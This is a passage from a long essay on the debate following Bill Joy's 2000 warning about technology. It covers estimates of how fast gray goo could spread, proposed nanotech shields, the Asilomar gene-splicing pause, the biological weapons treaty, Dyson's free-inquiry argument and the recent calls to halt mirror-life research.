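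The guidelines also deal mainly with accidents, which are probably the smaller danger. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose analysis *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, listed five abilities that gray goo would need to combine in one tiny package: moving around, surviving chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying its own blueprints, breaking down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and building copies of itself from them. A factory machine needs only the last ability, so it could hardly turn into gray goo by accident. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, likewise reported that nanotechnologists had found gray goo harder to design than they first imagined. Someone would have to build it on purpose, and such a person would ignore the guidelines.

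### How fast gray goo could spread

Joy's essay prompted the first serious attempt to quantify the threat from self-replicating machines. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how quickly such machines could consume the biosphere and whether anyone would notice in time.

He started with a replicator of about 70 million atoms that could copy itself in about 100 seconds. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms and contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of replicators. A single machine would reach that mass after 109 doublings, which would take about three hours. Machines released in one place and carried by the wind would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut the travelling time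 to 40 minutes.

Heat is harder to get around. Freitas estimated that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules. On his figures, the last doubling, in which the machines eat the second half of the biosphere, would give off about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The Earth can shed this heat only by getting warmer and radiating more into space. If the replicators work slowly enough to limit the warming to 4°C, the planet radiates about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more than before, roughly 500 times the power that humanity uses today. The time needed is then:

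5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules ÷ 10<sup>16</sup> watts = 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or roughly 20 months

Faster replicators would give off more heat, making them detectable sooner. Freitas concluded that in every case he examined, watchful authorities could detect gray goo early enough to deploy "effective defensive instrumentalities".

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to the Extropians' mailing list, Hal Finney (2000) welcomed Freitas's numbers but disagreed with his conclusion. He called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that the goo is trying to take over the biosphere without anyone noticing. He imagined someone saying, "Hey, we just lost New York," and being told that this was impossible because the global temperature had barely risen. He thought another of Freitas's cases more plausible, in which the planet heats up by about 19°C and the final stages take about seven months.

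The seven-month estimate depends heavily on how much heat the machines waste. Finney pointed out that green plants release only 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so Freitas was assuming nanomachines less efficient than plants. At 10 million joules per kilogram, the estimate falls to about three weeks. Drexler thought that 100,000 joules might be possible in theory, and at that level the same stages would take about six hours. Freitas had partly anticipated this point, arguing that early designs would be wasteful and that nobody knew how to build such an efficient one. His result is therefore a forecast about crude replicators and is much less reassuring about efficient ones.

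Gray dust, a case Freitas worked out himself, would give the shortest warning. These replicators would float in the air, live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and copy themselves about every 46 minutes. After 1.85 days they would block 1 percent of the sunlight, enough for instruments measuring the sun to first detect them. They would block nearly all of it 3.5 hours later, after multiplying a hundredfold. Freitas noted that better dust monitors might detect them at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. Even that would give only about 14 hours' notice at the same growth rate.

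Freitas still expected the defenders to win. The dust's growth would slow once it began to shade itself, and it would then need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Meanwhile a million towns could each launch 88 kilograms of defensive nanorobots, which would unfold a net around the Earth and sweep the atmosphere in about a day. The plan is sound only if those towns already have the nanorobots. Detection was the easier half of the problem, as Finney complained, and Freitas treated the other half as nearly solved.

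### Drexler's shield and Joy's objection

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a standing population of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Freitas estimated that inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, at 100 seconds per cell, would take about 10<sup>21</sup> machines. They would fit into 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large power stations.

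Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages while an attacker's machines were still multiplying. They could stockpile machines beforehand. Their machines would only need to fight, while the attacker's also had to reproduce and hide. And wrecking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. Once the attacker's machines stopped copying themselves and only destroyed things, the stockpile alone would remain a full advantage.

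Finney thought the defence would come too late. He argued that a system able to enter every cell on the planet and pick out the intruders would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that before anyone could build it, gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over". Joy had objected to shields in general on similar grounds, writing that the technologies were too powerful to guard against "in the time frame of interest". Neither gray goo nor a shield against it exists in 2026, but the objection still holds for any dangerous technology that is easier to build than a defence against it.

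Joy also objected that the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. Responding to Freitas in late 2000, he called such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it."

With about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> cells to inspect each year, a shield that wrongly attacked one healthy cell in a trillion would kill 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> of them. That is only about as many cells as there are in ten people, and the damage would be spread across the whole living world, so it would hardly matter. The real danger is a mistake that every machine makes at once, such as classifying a harmless kind of cell as an intruder. Freitas wanted defensive machines that could not copy themselves, which would keep a faulty shield from growing, but 10<sup>21</sup> machines would already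 be inside every living thing.

A computer defence caused this kind of harm in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers from intruders. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The software did this damage without any attacker because it ran on so many machines, had deep access to each one and received the same bad instruction everywhere at the same time. Joy was wrong that nothing could prevent this sort of failure, since careful testing probably would have, but he was right that the risk is inherent in the design. Technicians fixed the computers by restarting them and deleting a file, but a damaged ecosystem could not be restored that way.

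### Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil's favourite evidence that defences can keep up was the computer virus, a self-replicating program that had not existed a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. Instead, Kurzweil wrote in October 2000, an "immune system" of protective software and alert programmers had developed alongside them and was "largely effective". He put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

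He anticipated the reply that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and claimed that this strengthened his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, people release them lightly and society is fairly relaxed about stopping them. People would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill on a large scale.

Kurzweil gave no source for the one-tenth of 1 percent, and it is hard to check because there is no agreement on what to count. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. One-tenth of 1 percent of the American economy that year was about $29 billion, so Kurzweil's figure holds if the whole economy is counted as a benefit of computers. If only the digital part is counted, which government statisticians valued at about $2.6 trillion in 2022, the losses come to about 0.6 percent, six times his limit. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research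 firm, forecast a much larger worldwide cost of $10.5 trillion for 2025, about 9 percent of world output, but its total included lost productivity and harm to reputations.

Most of the losses reported to the FBI came from fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money, but Kurzweil was writing about programs that copy themselves. His judgement about these has held up well, and computers are plainly still worth having despite the damage such programs do. NotPetya, probably the most destructive so far, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017 by the White House's estimate, when the world economy was producing about $80 trillion a year.

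The comparison is a much weaker guide to other replicators. Programmers can fix a weakness in an operating system and send the correction to a billion machines within days, at almost no cost per copy. People who lose files can restore them from backups. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and injected into one person after another, and people who die in the meantime cannot be brought back. Joy had already drawn this contrast between networks and the physical world in his essay.

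As Kurzweil pointed out, fewer people would have a motive to release a deadly germ than a computer virus, but Joy's argument requires only one person to do it. The "vastly more intense" response that Kurzweil predicted might also come after the release, too late for many of the victims.

### Attack and defence in biology

Hans Moravec defended a similar view at Stanford. In the organism.earth transcript of his talk, he compared engineered diseases to dynamite. Knowledge of how to make explosives had spread everywhere, he said, but societies had developed ways to limit the harm. He expected a man-made disease to come from a well-funded military laboratory and perhaps do "considerable damage". The world would then mobilize, and "a thousand times as many people as created the disease" would work on stopping it. If medicine failed, he thought people might escape by becoming non-biological.

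He supported this with the history of life. The first organisms had no immune systems, he said, and evolved them after other organisms began to eat them. But we know only about the lineages that survived. A great many others presumably died out before they evolved a defence, so the survival of some is little reassurance that our own species would survive.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed that Moravec was right about the numbers. Hundreds of thousands of scientists and doctors turned to one virus, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of seeing the genetic sequence. Regulators still did not authorize a fully tested vaccine until December 2020. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Having a thousand times as many researchers does not make the work a thousand times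 faster, because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill in a clinical trial, and factories take time to produce billions of doses. An attacker can also prepare in secret for years, while defenders usually start when people begin to fall ill.

Joy pressed Merkle on this issue at the symposium, but attendees remembered his question differently. In one version, Joy asked whether biological weapons favour attack or defence. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report posted on the Ceptual Institute's website four days later, gives the question as "Is nanotechnology mainly offensive or defensive?" and says Merkle "fudged" his reply. The wording matters because Merkle could have given a respectable answer about nanotechnology, where engineers can choose safe designs and stockpile defensive machines. He had no comparable answer for biology, since germs already carry their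 own instructions.

Joy's view gained support in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off mirror bacteria, and the bacteria's natural predators might fail to digest them. The scientists thought that nobody could build mirror bacteria for at least a decade, but they doubted that drugs or other countermeasures could contain them if they spread through the environment. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making them.

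Mirror bacteria are an extreme case, and defences against more ordinary germs have improved greatly since 2000. Laboratories can read the genome of a new virus in hours and design a vaccine against it almost at once. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and testing sewage for new germs would help against many diseases, including ones nobody has thought of. Unlike a vaccine, these measures can be in place before an attack, which answers much of Joy's worry about time. They also have none of the autoimmune risk he saw in Drexler's shield.

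### When one failure is enough

Kurzweil's figure for computer viruses compares all the damage with all the benefit, which is a sensible way to judge losses that people can recover from. A company that loses a million dollars to a virus and gains a billion from its computers has come out ahead. The method fails when a single loss can wipe out everything, because nobody is left to collect the later gains.

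If a defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each dangerous release, and the releases are independent, its chance of stopping all of 100 releases is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. Raising the rate to 99.9 percent gives it about a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100, but only about a 37 percent chance of stopping 1,000. Where one failure is final, the defence has to keep improving as fast as the number of attempts grows. Joy expected that number to grow quickly as more people gained the means.

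A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 1,000 releases without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as three in 1,000 per release, by a common statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 1,000 releases would be about 95 percent. The uncertainty is larger in practice because past computer viruses are a poor sample of future plagues.

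If no defence can be perfect, it makes sense to reduce the number of attempts as well. Freitas was more confident in defences than almost anyone, yet his top recommendation was an immediate international moratorium on artificial, non-biological machines that could forage for themselves and reproduce. This amounts to fine-grained relinquishment. He also asked for satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots and for a long research programme on countermeasures. Joy moved some way towards him. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him in late 2003 as saying that the technologies were not going to halt on their own, so people should try to give "the good guys a head start."

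## Freeman Dyson's case for free inquiry

Freeman Dyson shared Joy's fear of what biology might make possible, but he did not want anyone to give up the research, and he had no defensive technology to propose. He trusted biologists, who he thought had a long record of spotting dangers and voluntarily limiting their work.

Dyson first answered Joy in the letters *Wired* printed in July 2000. He wrote that biotechnology was the real danger and complained that Joy's article would breed distrust. He made the full case at Davos in January 2001 and published it two years later in The New York Review of Books, in his review of *Prey*.

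### The debate at Davos

Dyson described two ways of responding to dangers that nobody yet understands well. The precautionary view is that people must not take any action that raises the risk of a major disaster, whatever the drawbacks of the ban and whatever benefits it prevents. The libertarian view is that every action carries some risk, so people have to weigh risks against benefits and count lost freedom as a harm. He cast Joy as the spokesman for precaution. Dyson took the extreme libertarian side because the organizers had asked him to, so the speech alone is poor evidence of what he believed. But in the review, speaking for himself, he wrote that he opposed censoring scientific inquiry.

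The precautionary label fits Joy badly. He accepted golden rice, and he wanted companies to carry insurance, which makes sense only if some risky work continues. The strict precautionary principle is also hard for anyone to follow. Stopping vaccine research would raise the risk of a natural plague, so the principle seems to forbid both stopping the research and continuing it. Weighing risks against benefits can still support a ban, since even a person who values freedom highly can decide that a particular experiment isn't worth the risk.

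At a seminar in Davos, Joy made a suggestion that was not among his five steps. He said that ordinary people should at least be able to vote on whether such research continued, according to an *International Herald Tribune* article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy at World Economic Forum*. This partly answered the *Wired* reader who had asked who gets to decide. The newspaper's writer called the idea "obviously impractical", because voters know too little about the subjects and could not learn fast enough. The Foresight Institute's commentator added that some of the countries developing technology don't let people vote. Most of the dozen famous scientists at the seminar disputed Joy's pessimism.

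### The physics of Prey

In Crichton's novel, a Silicon Valley company loses its Army contract for tiny spying robots. Julia, who works on the project, has put living bacteria into the machines so that they can reproduce and evolve. She releases a swarm, which preys on wildlife and later chases her husband, Jack, as fast as he can run. Yet the machines are supposed to be small enough to swim through the capillaries of the lungs, so each can be no bigger than a red blood cell, about eight thousandths of a millimetre across.

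Dyson pointed out that nothing so small can fly fast. To a machine of that size, air is a thick fluid, and he compared flying through it to a person swimming through molasses. A rough calculation shows why. The drag on a very small, slow object is proportional to its length times its speed. The power it needs is drag times speed, and so is proportional to length × speed². If the motor takes up a fixed share of the machine, the power available grows with the machine's volume, or length³. At top speed the two are equal:

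length × speed² ∝ length³, so speed ∝ length

A machine half as long can therefore go only half as fast. Dyson put the upper limit for a nanorobot the size of a blood cell at a tenth of an inch (2.5 millimetres) per second, "barely fast enough to chase a snail". He did not show his working, but scaling down a honeybee gives a similar answer. A bee about 15 millimetres long flies at about seven metres per second. A nanorobot is some 1,900 times shorter, so it would fly at just under four millimetres per second. A powerful motor might beat Dyson's limit, but Jack could still outwalk a swarm moving at fifty times that speed.

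This rules out the chase in the novel but not gray goo, because a germ or a replicator does not need to outrun people if coughs or the wind can carry it.

Dyson did not think the mistakes in *Prey* mattered much. He compared the book to *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's 1957 novel in which fallout from a nuclear war slowly kills everyone on Earth. Dyson said Shute got almost all the details wrong, and noted that people could have protected themselves under a few feet of dirt. But the book taught the world that nuclear war means death. Dyson thought *Prey* had an equally important message, that "biological knowledge irresponsibly applied means death". He also found Julia believable. She is a capable, well-meaning person who gambles on a dangerous technology because her company will fail otherwise. Joy worried about much the same kind of commercial pressure.

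A novel is not evidence, and Dyson said he was assuming its message to be true. He explained the danger much as Joy did. "The dangers arise from knowledge," he wrote, and not from any particular gadget. In *Weapons and Hope*, a summary of the debate in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Kevin Finneran describes Dyson as arguing that knowledge is not the problem. This simplifies Dyson's position. He thought that knowledge was dangerous and that people should pursue it anyway, so he needed to show that they could do so without disaster.

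### The gene-splicing moratorium

Dyson's best example was gene-splicing, in which scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put the result into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it. In the 1970s some of them began to worry that they might, for example, put the gene for a deadly toxin into a bacterium that normally lives in people, and that the bacterium might then spread from person to person.

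In Dyson's account, the biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a halt to all such experiments, and their colleagues around the world stopped for ten months. During that time, two international conferences worked out which experiments to allow. Biologists adopted the rules voluntarily, followed them from then on, and caused no serious health hazards in twenty-five years. Dyson called this "a shining example of responsible citizenship".

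Dyson's account simplifies the history slightly. Scientists were already splicing DNA in the early 1970s, not from 1975 as he says. Singer co-signed a letter of warning in 1973. In July 1974, Berg and ten others asked colleagues to pause only two kinds of gene-splicing experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. The pause ended in February 1975, after about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

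The participants at the Asilomar meeting matched the precautions to the risk. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the safest experiments, while the riskier ones needed sealed rooms and filtered air. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would probably do no harm. The participants agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

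"Voluntarily" is only partly right, because the National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, also intervened. It called a temporary halt to the riskier experiments in 1976 and passed a local law on gene-splicing the following year.

It is unclear how much the rules contributed to the good safety record, because the experiments may have been safer than people feared. The decision to relax the rules suggests that this is at least partly true. But the pause did little harm. By 1978 scientists had used spliced genes to make human insulin in bacteria, and diabetics could buy it a few years later. This counts against the claim, made by several of Joy's critics, that holding back must cause a great many deaths.

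Asilomar is a less helpful guide to the dangers Joy described. The biologists of 1975 were a small community, most of them depended on public money, and few had companies to protect. Joy worried about firms racing one another for profit and about people who wanted to do harm. Asilomar's organizers had left biological weapons off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on accidents. Soviet biologists attended, and by then their government had secretly begun to apply the new genetics to weapons.

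### Nixon and the biological weapons treaty

Dyson's other example was the end of the American biological weapons programme, which he credited largely to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. Meselson was a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger, who became Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson persuaded Kissinger, and Kissinger persuaded Nixon, that the weapons were more dangerous to the United States than to any enemy. It was hard to think of a situation in which America would want to use them, and terrorists might plausibly get hold of some.

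In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme and destroy its stockpile. He didn't need a treaty or the Senate's approval. Britain had given up its own offensive programme in the 1950s and had proposed an international ban before Nixon acted, although Dyson says it quickly followed the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permanently prohibited the weapons for the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and the many countries that signed later.

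Dyson contrasted biologists with the physicists, who had pushed the nuclear bomb forward with great enthusiasm. Most biologists had nothing to do with weapons, and he thought most of the few who did were against them. His view is unlikely to be true of the Soviet Union, whose biological weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

He defended the convention despite the Soviet violations. He argued that without it, no country would have legal grounds to complain or take preventive action when it discovered a biological weapons programme elsewhere.

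The Soviet case shows how little those grounds could help. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government raised the matter the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention lets a member take its complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Meselson looked into the outbreak and for years found the Soviet explanation plausible. He was able to lead a team to Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the team showed that the anthrax had come from the laboratory. The convention has probably done more good by making biological weapons disreputable, so that most governments have never wanted them and those that did had to hide the work.

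Joy had used the same history to argue the opposite. His list of first steps cites biological weapons as a case where relinquishment was "the obvious wise choice". Dyson quotes that line, then complains that Joy ignores the long history of biologists regulating dangerous technologies. The complaint is fair about gene-splicing but not about weapons. Both men could cite Nixon's decision in their favor because it gave up a weapon, as Joy wanted, and left the science alone, as Dyson wanted. The decision does not show what to do when the research itself is dangerous.

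### Milton and the licensing of books

Dyson turned for that problem to *Areopagitica*, the poet John Milton's 1644 address to the English Parliament, which argued against Parliament's order that nobody could print a book without a licence. Dyson suggested reading the text with "experiment" in place of "book". The comparison predated Davos. His 1979 memoir, *Disturbing the Universe*, has a chapter titled "Areopagitica", in which he recalls serving on a citizens' committee that considered gene-splicing in Princeton.

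Dyson began by granting that Parliament's fear was reasonable. Religious doctrines helped to drive the wars of the seventeenth century, so a book could get people killed, and nobody could take back an idea once it was in print. Dyson said England had just emerged from its civil war, but the war was in its third year when Milton wrote, which makes Milton's position braver. Milton admitted that books, like the dragon's teeth sown in Greek myth, could "spring up armed men". He would let the state watch books closely and punish the harmful ones "thereafter", which Dyson called the important word, but he would not let a censor stop a book before anyone had read it.

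Milton also thought that good and evil are made of the same material, so a law that removes one removes the other. Kurzweil said much the same about technology. Finally, Milton praised the intellectual energy of the English. Foreigners travelled from as far away as Transylvania to learn from them. Dyson thought twenty-first-century Americans had as much reason to be proud.

This is hard to apply to experiments because punishment afterwards requires survivors to carry it out. Punishment works by deterring people and by stopping offenders from repeating the harm, and it could do neither if an engineered plague killed everyone. It would also be little use against someone like Kaczynski, who might go ahead even if he expected to be caught or to die, or against a careless researcher who was the first victim of the accident.

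Milton's rule works well enough for smaller harms. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, although an international meeting of scientists had called such work irresponsible three years earlier. A Chinese court sent him to prison. He had put a few children at risk, everyone knew who was responsible, and the sentence gave other scientists a reason not to copy him.

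Books also cause harm differently from viruses. A wicked book can't do much damage until readers believe it, and before then other writers can answer it. Milton was counting on truth to win such arguments. A virus can harm people whatever they believe, so writers can't stop it by arguing against it.

An accident announced in the month of the Davos debate gives Dyson some support. Australian scientists trying to engineer a contraceptive vaccine for mice unintentionally created a disease that killed the mice. According to a news report that Clements reposted, Joy cited the case in a talk soon afterwards as proof that scientists might kill people by accident. But a censor would almost certainly have approved the experiment, because nobody foresaw the result. A ban in advance is useful only against dangers that people can predict. Preventing this accident would have required giving up a whole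 line of research that looked harmless.

Dyson's example is harder to reconcile with Milton. The gene-splicing rules prohibited some experiments before they had hurt anyone, which is what Milton said a government should not do to books. Dyson could have replied that the biologists restrained themselves, whereas Milton was attacking a state censor. But that reply depends on who forbids the experiment, rather than on the word "thereafter." Nor would it apply to the National Institutes of Health, which is part of the government.

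Milton was not as consistent as Dyson's quotations suggest, either. He refused to extend his tolerance to Roman Catholicism, and in 1651 he worked as a licenser for a government newspaper. Dyson's position makes more sense as a strong presumption in favour of research, with advance bans for the few experiments that the experts themselves consider too dangerous. That is much less libertarian than the part he played at Davos, and close to Kurzweil's narrower bans.

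### Mirror life

Biologists have called for other pauses since Dyson's review. In January 2012, researchers who had been making bird flu spread more easily between mammals agreed to stop for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. The December 2024 warning against mirror bacteria was more ambitious, because it aimed to prevent the creation of something that nobody could yet make.

Many molecules, like hands, can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called chirality. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. In a mirror bacterium, these forms would be reversed. Its molecules would still fit one another, so in theory it would live and multiply normally, but the molecules of its natural enemies might not fit it.

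Mirror bacteria could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, because its molecules have the wrong handedness. They might survive anyway, as Ireland (2026) explains in *Danger in the mirror*. Some microbes live on simple substances that have no handedness, such as carbon dioxide, and others could find enough fatty acids and fermentation products inside animals or in the soil. With few natural enemies, mirror bacteria might spread even on a poor diet.

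In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter and the geneticist Craig Venter, warned of a danger they understood and told everyone else to stop. Dyson admired this kind of conduct. Making mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of these scientists, according to *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), a press release from Venter's institute, JCVI.

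They were slow to do it, though. Ireland recounts that scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and urged people to think the matter through before starting. Funders still treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build them, and Chinese and European agencies paid for related work. People did not heed a warning until more than thirty years after the first one.

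Mirror life also tests Milton's claim that good and evil are inseparable. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and they pose little danger because they cannot reproduce. Sebastian Oehm, one of Adamala's co-authors, said in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the debate was easier than most because mirror bacteria "are not very useful, but very dangerous". They might have some uses, though. *Слишком опасно* ("Too Dangerous"), Andreev's 2026 article for the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, mentions the idea of mirror cells that would live inside a patient and make drugs where the body needs them. It also quotes a scientist named Shmakov, who believes a total ban would only do harm. Still, Adamala and colleagues could recommend giving up the bacteria and keeping the molecules, a separation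 that Milton's argument implies is impossible.

Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in animals. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on chirality, and that chemists could make mirror versions of the others. His point about antibiotics is good, because a mirror drug should affect a mirror bacterium exactly as the ordinary drug affects an ordinary one. But doctors would have to get the drugs to patients all over the world, and nobody could treat every wild animal and plant. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, is funding experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. These experiments can settle much of the disagreement without anyone creating a mirror organism.

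### Fifty years after Asilomar

In February 2025 scientists and policymakers returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the gene-splicing meeting. Participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This reverses the burden of proof in *Areopagitica*, where a book may circulate freely until it does harm. In June a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris reached a similar view. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution, and several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life.

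Some signatories of the Asilomar statement did not think such statements were enough. They argued in Think Global Health that scientists' concerns "must now turn into durable policy". They wrote that once the technology existed, it was hard to imagine how anyone could stop a person who was motivated enough from using it. Joy had made the same argument in 2000 for acting before the discoveries were made. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials tended at first to think self-regulation might be enough, but that many of the experts changed their minds after working through scenarios of how it could fail.

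The policies are still mostly proposals. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) suggested an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which is close to the oath Joy wanted. Others propose banning mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention, or forbidding companies to sell long stretches of mirror DNA. As of February 2026, the major scientific bodies had not issued a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed because he thought it was uncontroversial to ask people not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. In October *The Economist* was still urging regulators to act.

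The harder disagreement is over earlier steps. A cell makes its proteins with a ribosome, a structure of more than 50 proteins and several strands of RNA, and nobody has built a mirror version. One would help chemists make mirror medicines cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made one. He could accept it if the makers never put it into a cell, but he does not say how anyone would enforce that. Oehm thinks the line should fall well short of a living bacterium, because otherwise a small violation would be enough to put the world at risk. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher argued at a Geneva meeting for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules. An early line is safer but forbids more useful research, so the critics of relinquishment have a stronger case here than they do over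 the bacteria themselves.

There is some time to decide, since estimates of the time needed to create mirror life range from 10 to 30 years and Adamala and colleagues know of nobody who is trying. But *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that laboratories have already made several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could let more people attempt the rest.

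Nobody has a proven way to detect mirror life. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham proposed the first test in November 2026. They would stain a sample with fluorescent probes and measure which way the emitted light twists, since mirror molecules should twist it in the opposite direction from ordinary ones. They have not yet tried the method, but they can start by testing it on ordinary cells.

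## Brand, Kelly and others on how society slows and steers technology

Dyson trusted biologists to restrain themselves, while Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly and two researchers at Xerox looked to the customers, voters, neighbours and courts that can slow or redirect a technology. Joy had written that people were entering the new century "with no plan, no control, no brakes". Brand, Kelly and the Xerox researchers replied, in different ways, that brakes existed or that people could build them.

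### Brand's essay in Time

Brand (2000) replied in *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, which *Time* published on 19 June 2000. He began with the telephone, the car, television and the jet airliner, which each changed society rapidly for a while and then became stable because the market came to reward them more for staying the same than for changing. Brand called this "lock-in". For example, a Boeing 707 in 1958 cruised about as fast as a new airliner does today.

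Brand thought computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology were different from other technologies because each supplies the tools for its own next stage. Engineers use new chips to design the chips that follow, and Brand was sure that nanobots, once perfected, would soon be making better nanobots. The fields also speed one another up. In 2000 researchers were using computers to map the human genome and exploring DNA as a medium for computing.

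Kurzweil described the same loop with enthusiasm. Brand worried that it made the technologies "unstable, unpredictable and unreliable", and that civilization might become so too because whole sectors of society run on them. If only an elite could keep up, everyone else would understand less and less about how the world worked. People can understand natural biology "because it holds still", he wrote, but they have no chance to understand a technology that keeps accelerating. Planning would become harder too, and a society that stops planning is likely to become brittle. He imagined violent economic swings, wars with vicious new weapons, and technologies that failed on a massive scale or wore people down with constant small faults.

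Stewart Brand wrote, "Perhaps what civilization needs is a NOT-SO-FAST button." He then listed the usual objections: rapid progress in computing had produced the Internet, a free society can't easily hold technology back, and if one country gave up the next technological revolution, another would gladly take it up. He did not answer these objections or say who would control the button.

Instead he pointed to brakes that nobody has to design. The populations of rich countries were aging, and many people were already tired of keeping up with new gadgets. If enough of them stopped buying, the market for change could dry up and lock-in might return. Conservative religious groups might see a technology as a moral threat, and political groups as an economic or cultural one. Powerful single-issue voting blocs could form, like the one against abortion, and terrorists like Kaczynski could emerge.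 Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, wrote in a letter to Wired that of course there were brakes, and that he more often wondered "where the gas pedals are".

These forces don't specifically slow dangerous technology. Customers who are tired of new phones won't slow down a laboratory working on viruses. Kaczynski killed the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, none of whom was developing technology that could end the world.

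Brand expected some technologies to advance quickly and others to stall. Technologies might accelerate themselves, but they were "not self-determining", because people keep renegotiating what they will accept. He thought the overall trend would be toward a "dynamic middle", with change "much slower than the optimists expect" but much faster than the pessimists thought humanity could bear.

Joy and Kurzweil expected technology to advance at roughly the same speed but disagreed about whether people could survive it. If Joy was right about how much humanity can bear, Brand's middle course would delay disaster but not prevent it.

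Brand's prediction that the technologies would move at different rates has held up well. The project that produced the first draft of the human genome cost about $3 billion, and twenty years later a laboratory could sequence a person's genome for less than $1,000. But better tools don't always bring faster results. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Nobody has built the predicted nanobots that could build better versions of themselves.

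In July, *Wired* closed its pages of letters with one from Brand. He wrote that everyone agreed there was an iceberg, and that the question was whether it would hit the ship, miss the ship or replace it. He then offered an "unthinkable" alternative, that "the ship will slow down and study the iceberg for a while".

Brand was teasing an industry that hardly ever considered slowing down, but he took the iceberg seriously, as the essay in *Time* shows. He was also asking for less than Joy, who wanted to rule out some destinations for good, not just slow the ship. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026, partly for work on alignment, is a small example of what Brand had in mind.

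He was wrong that everyone agreed about the iceberg. Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at the University of California, wrote in the same pages that nobody had yet made a bug-free word processor, and that her health insurer needed four people to process a $50 claim. She thought the world was very far from Joy's apocalypse.

### Kelly's Intended Effects Impact Report

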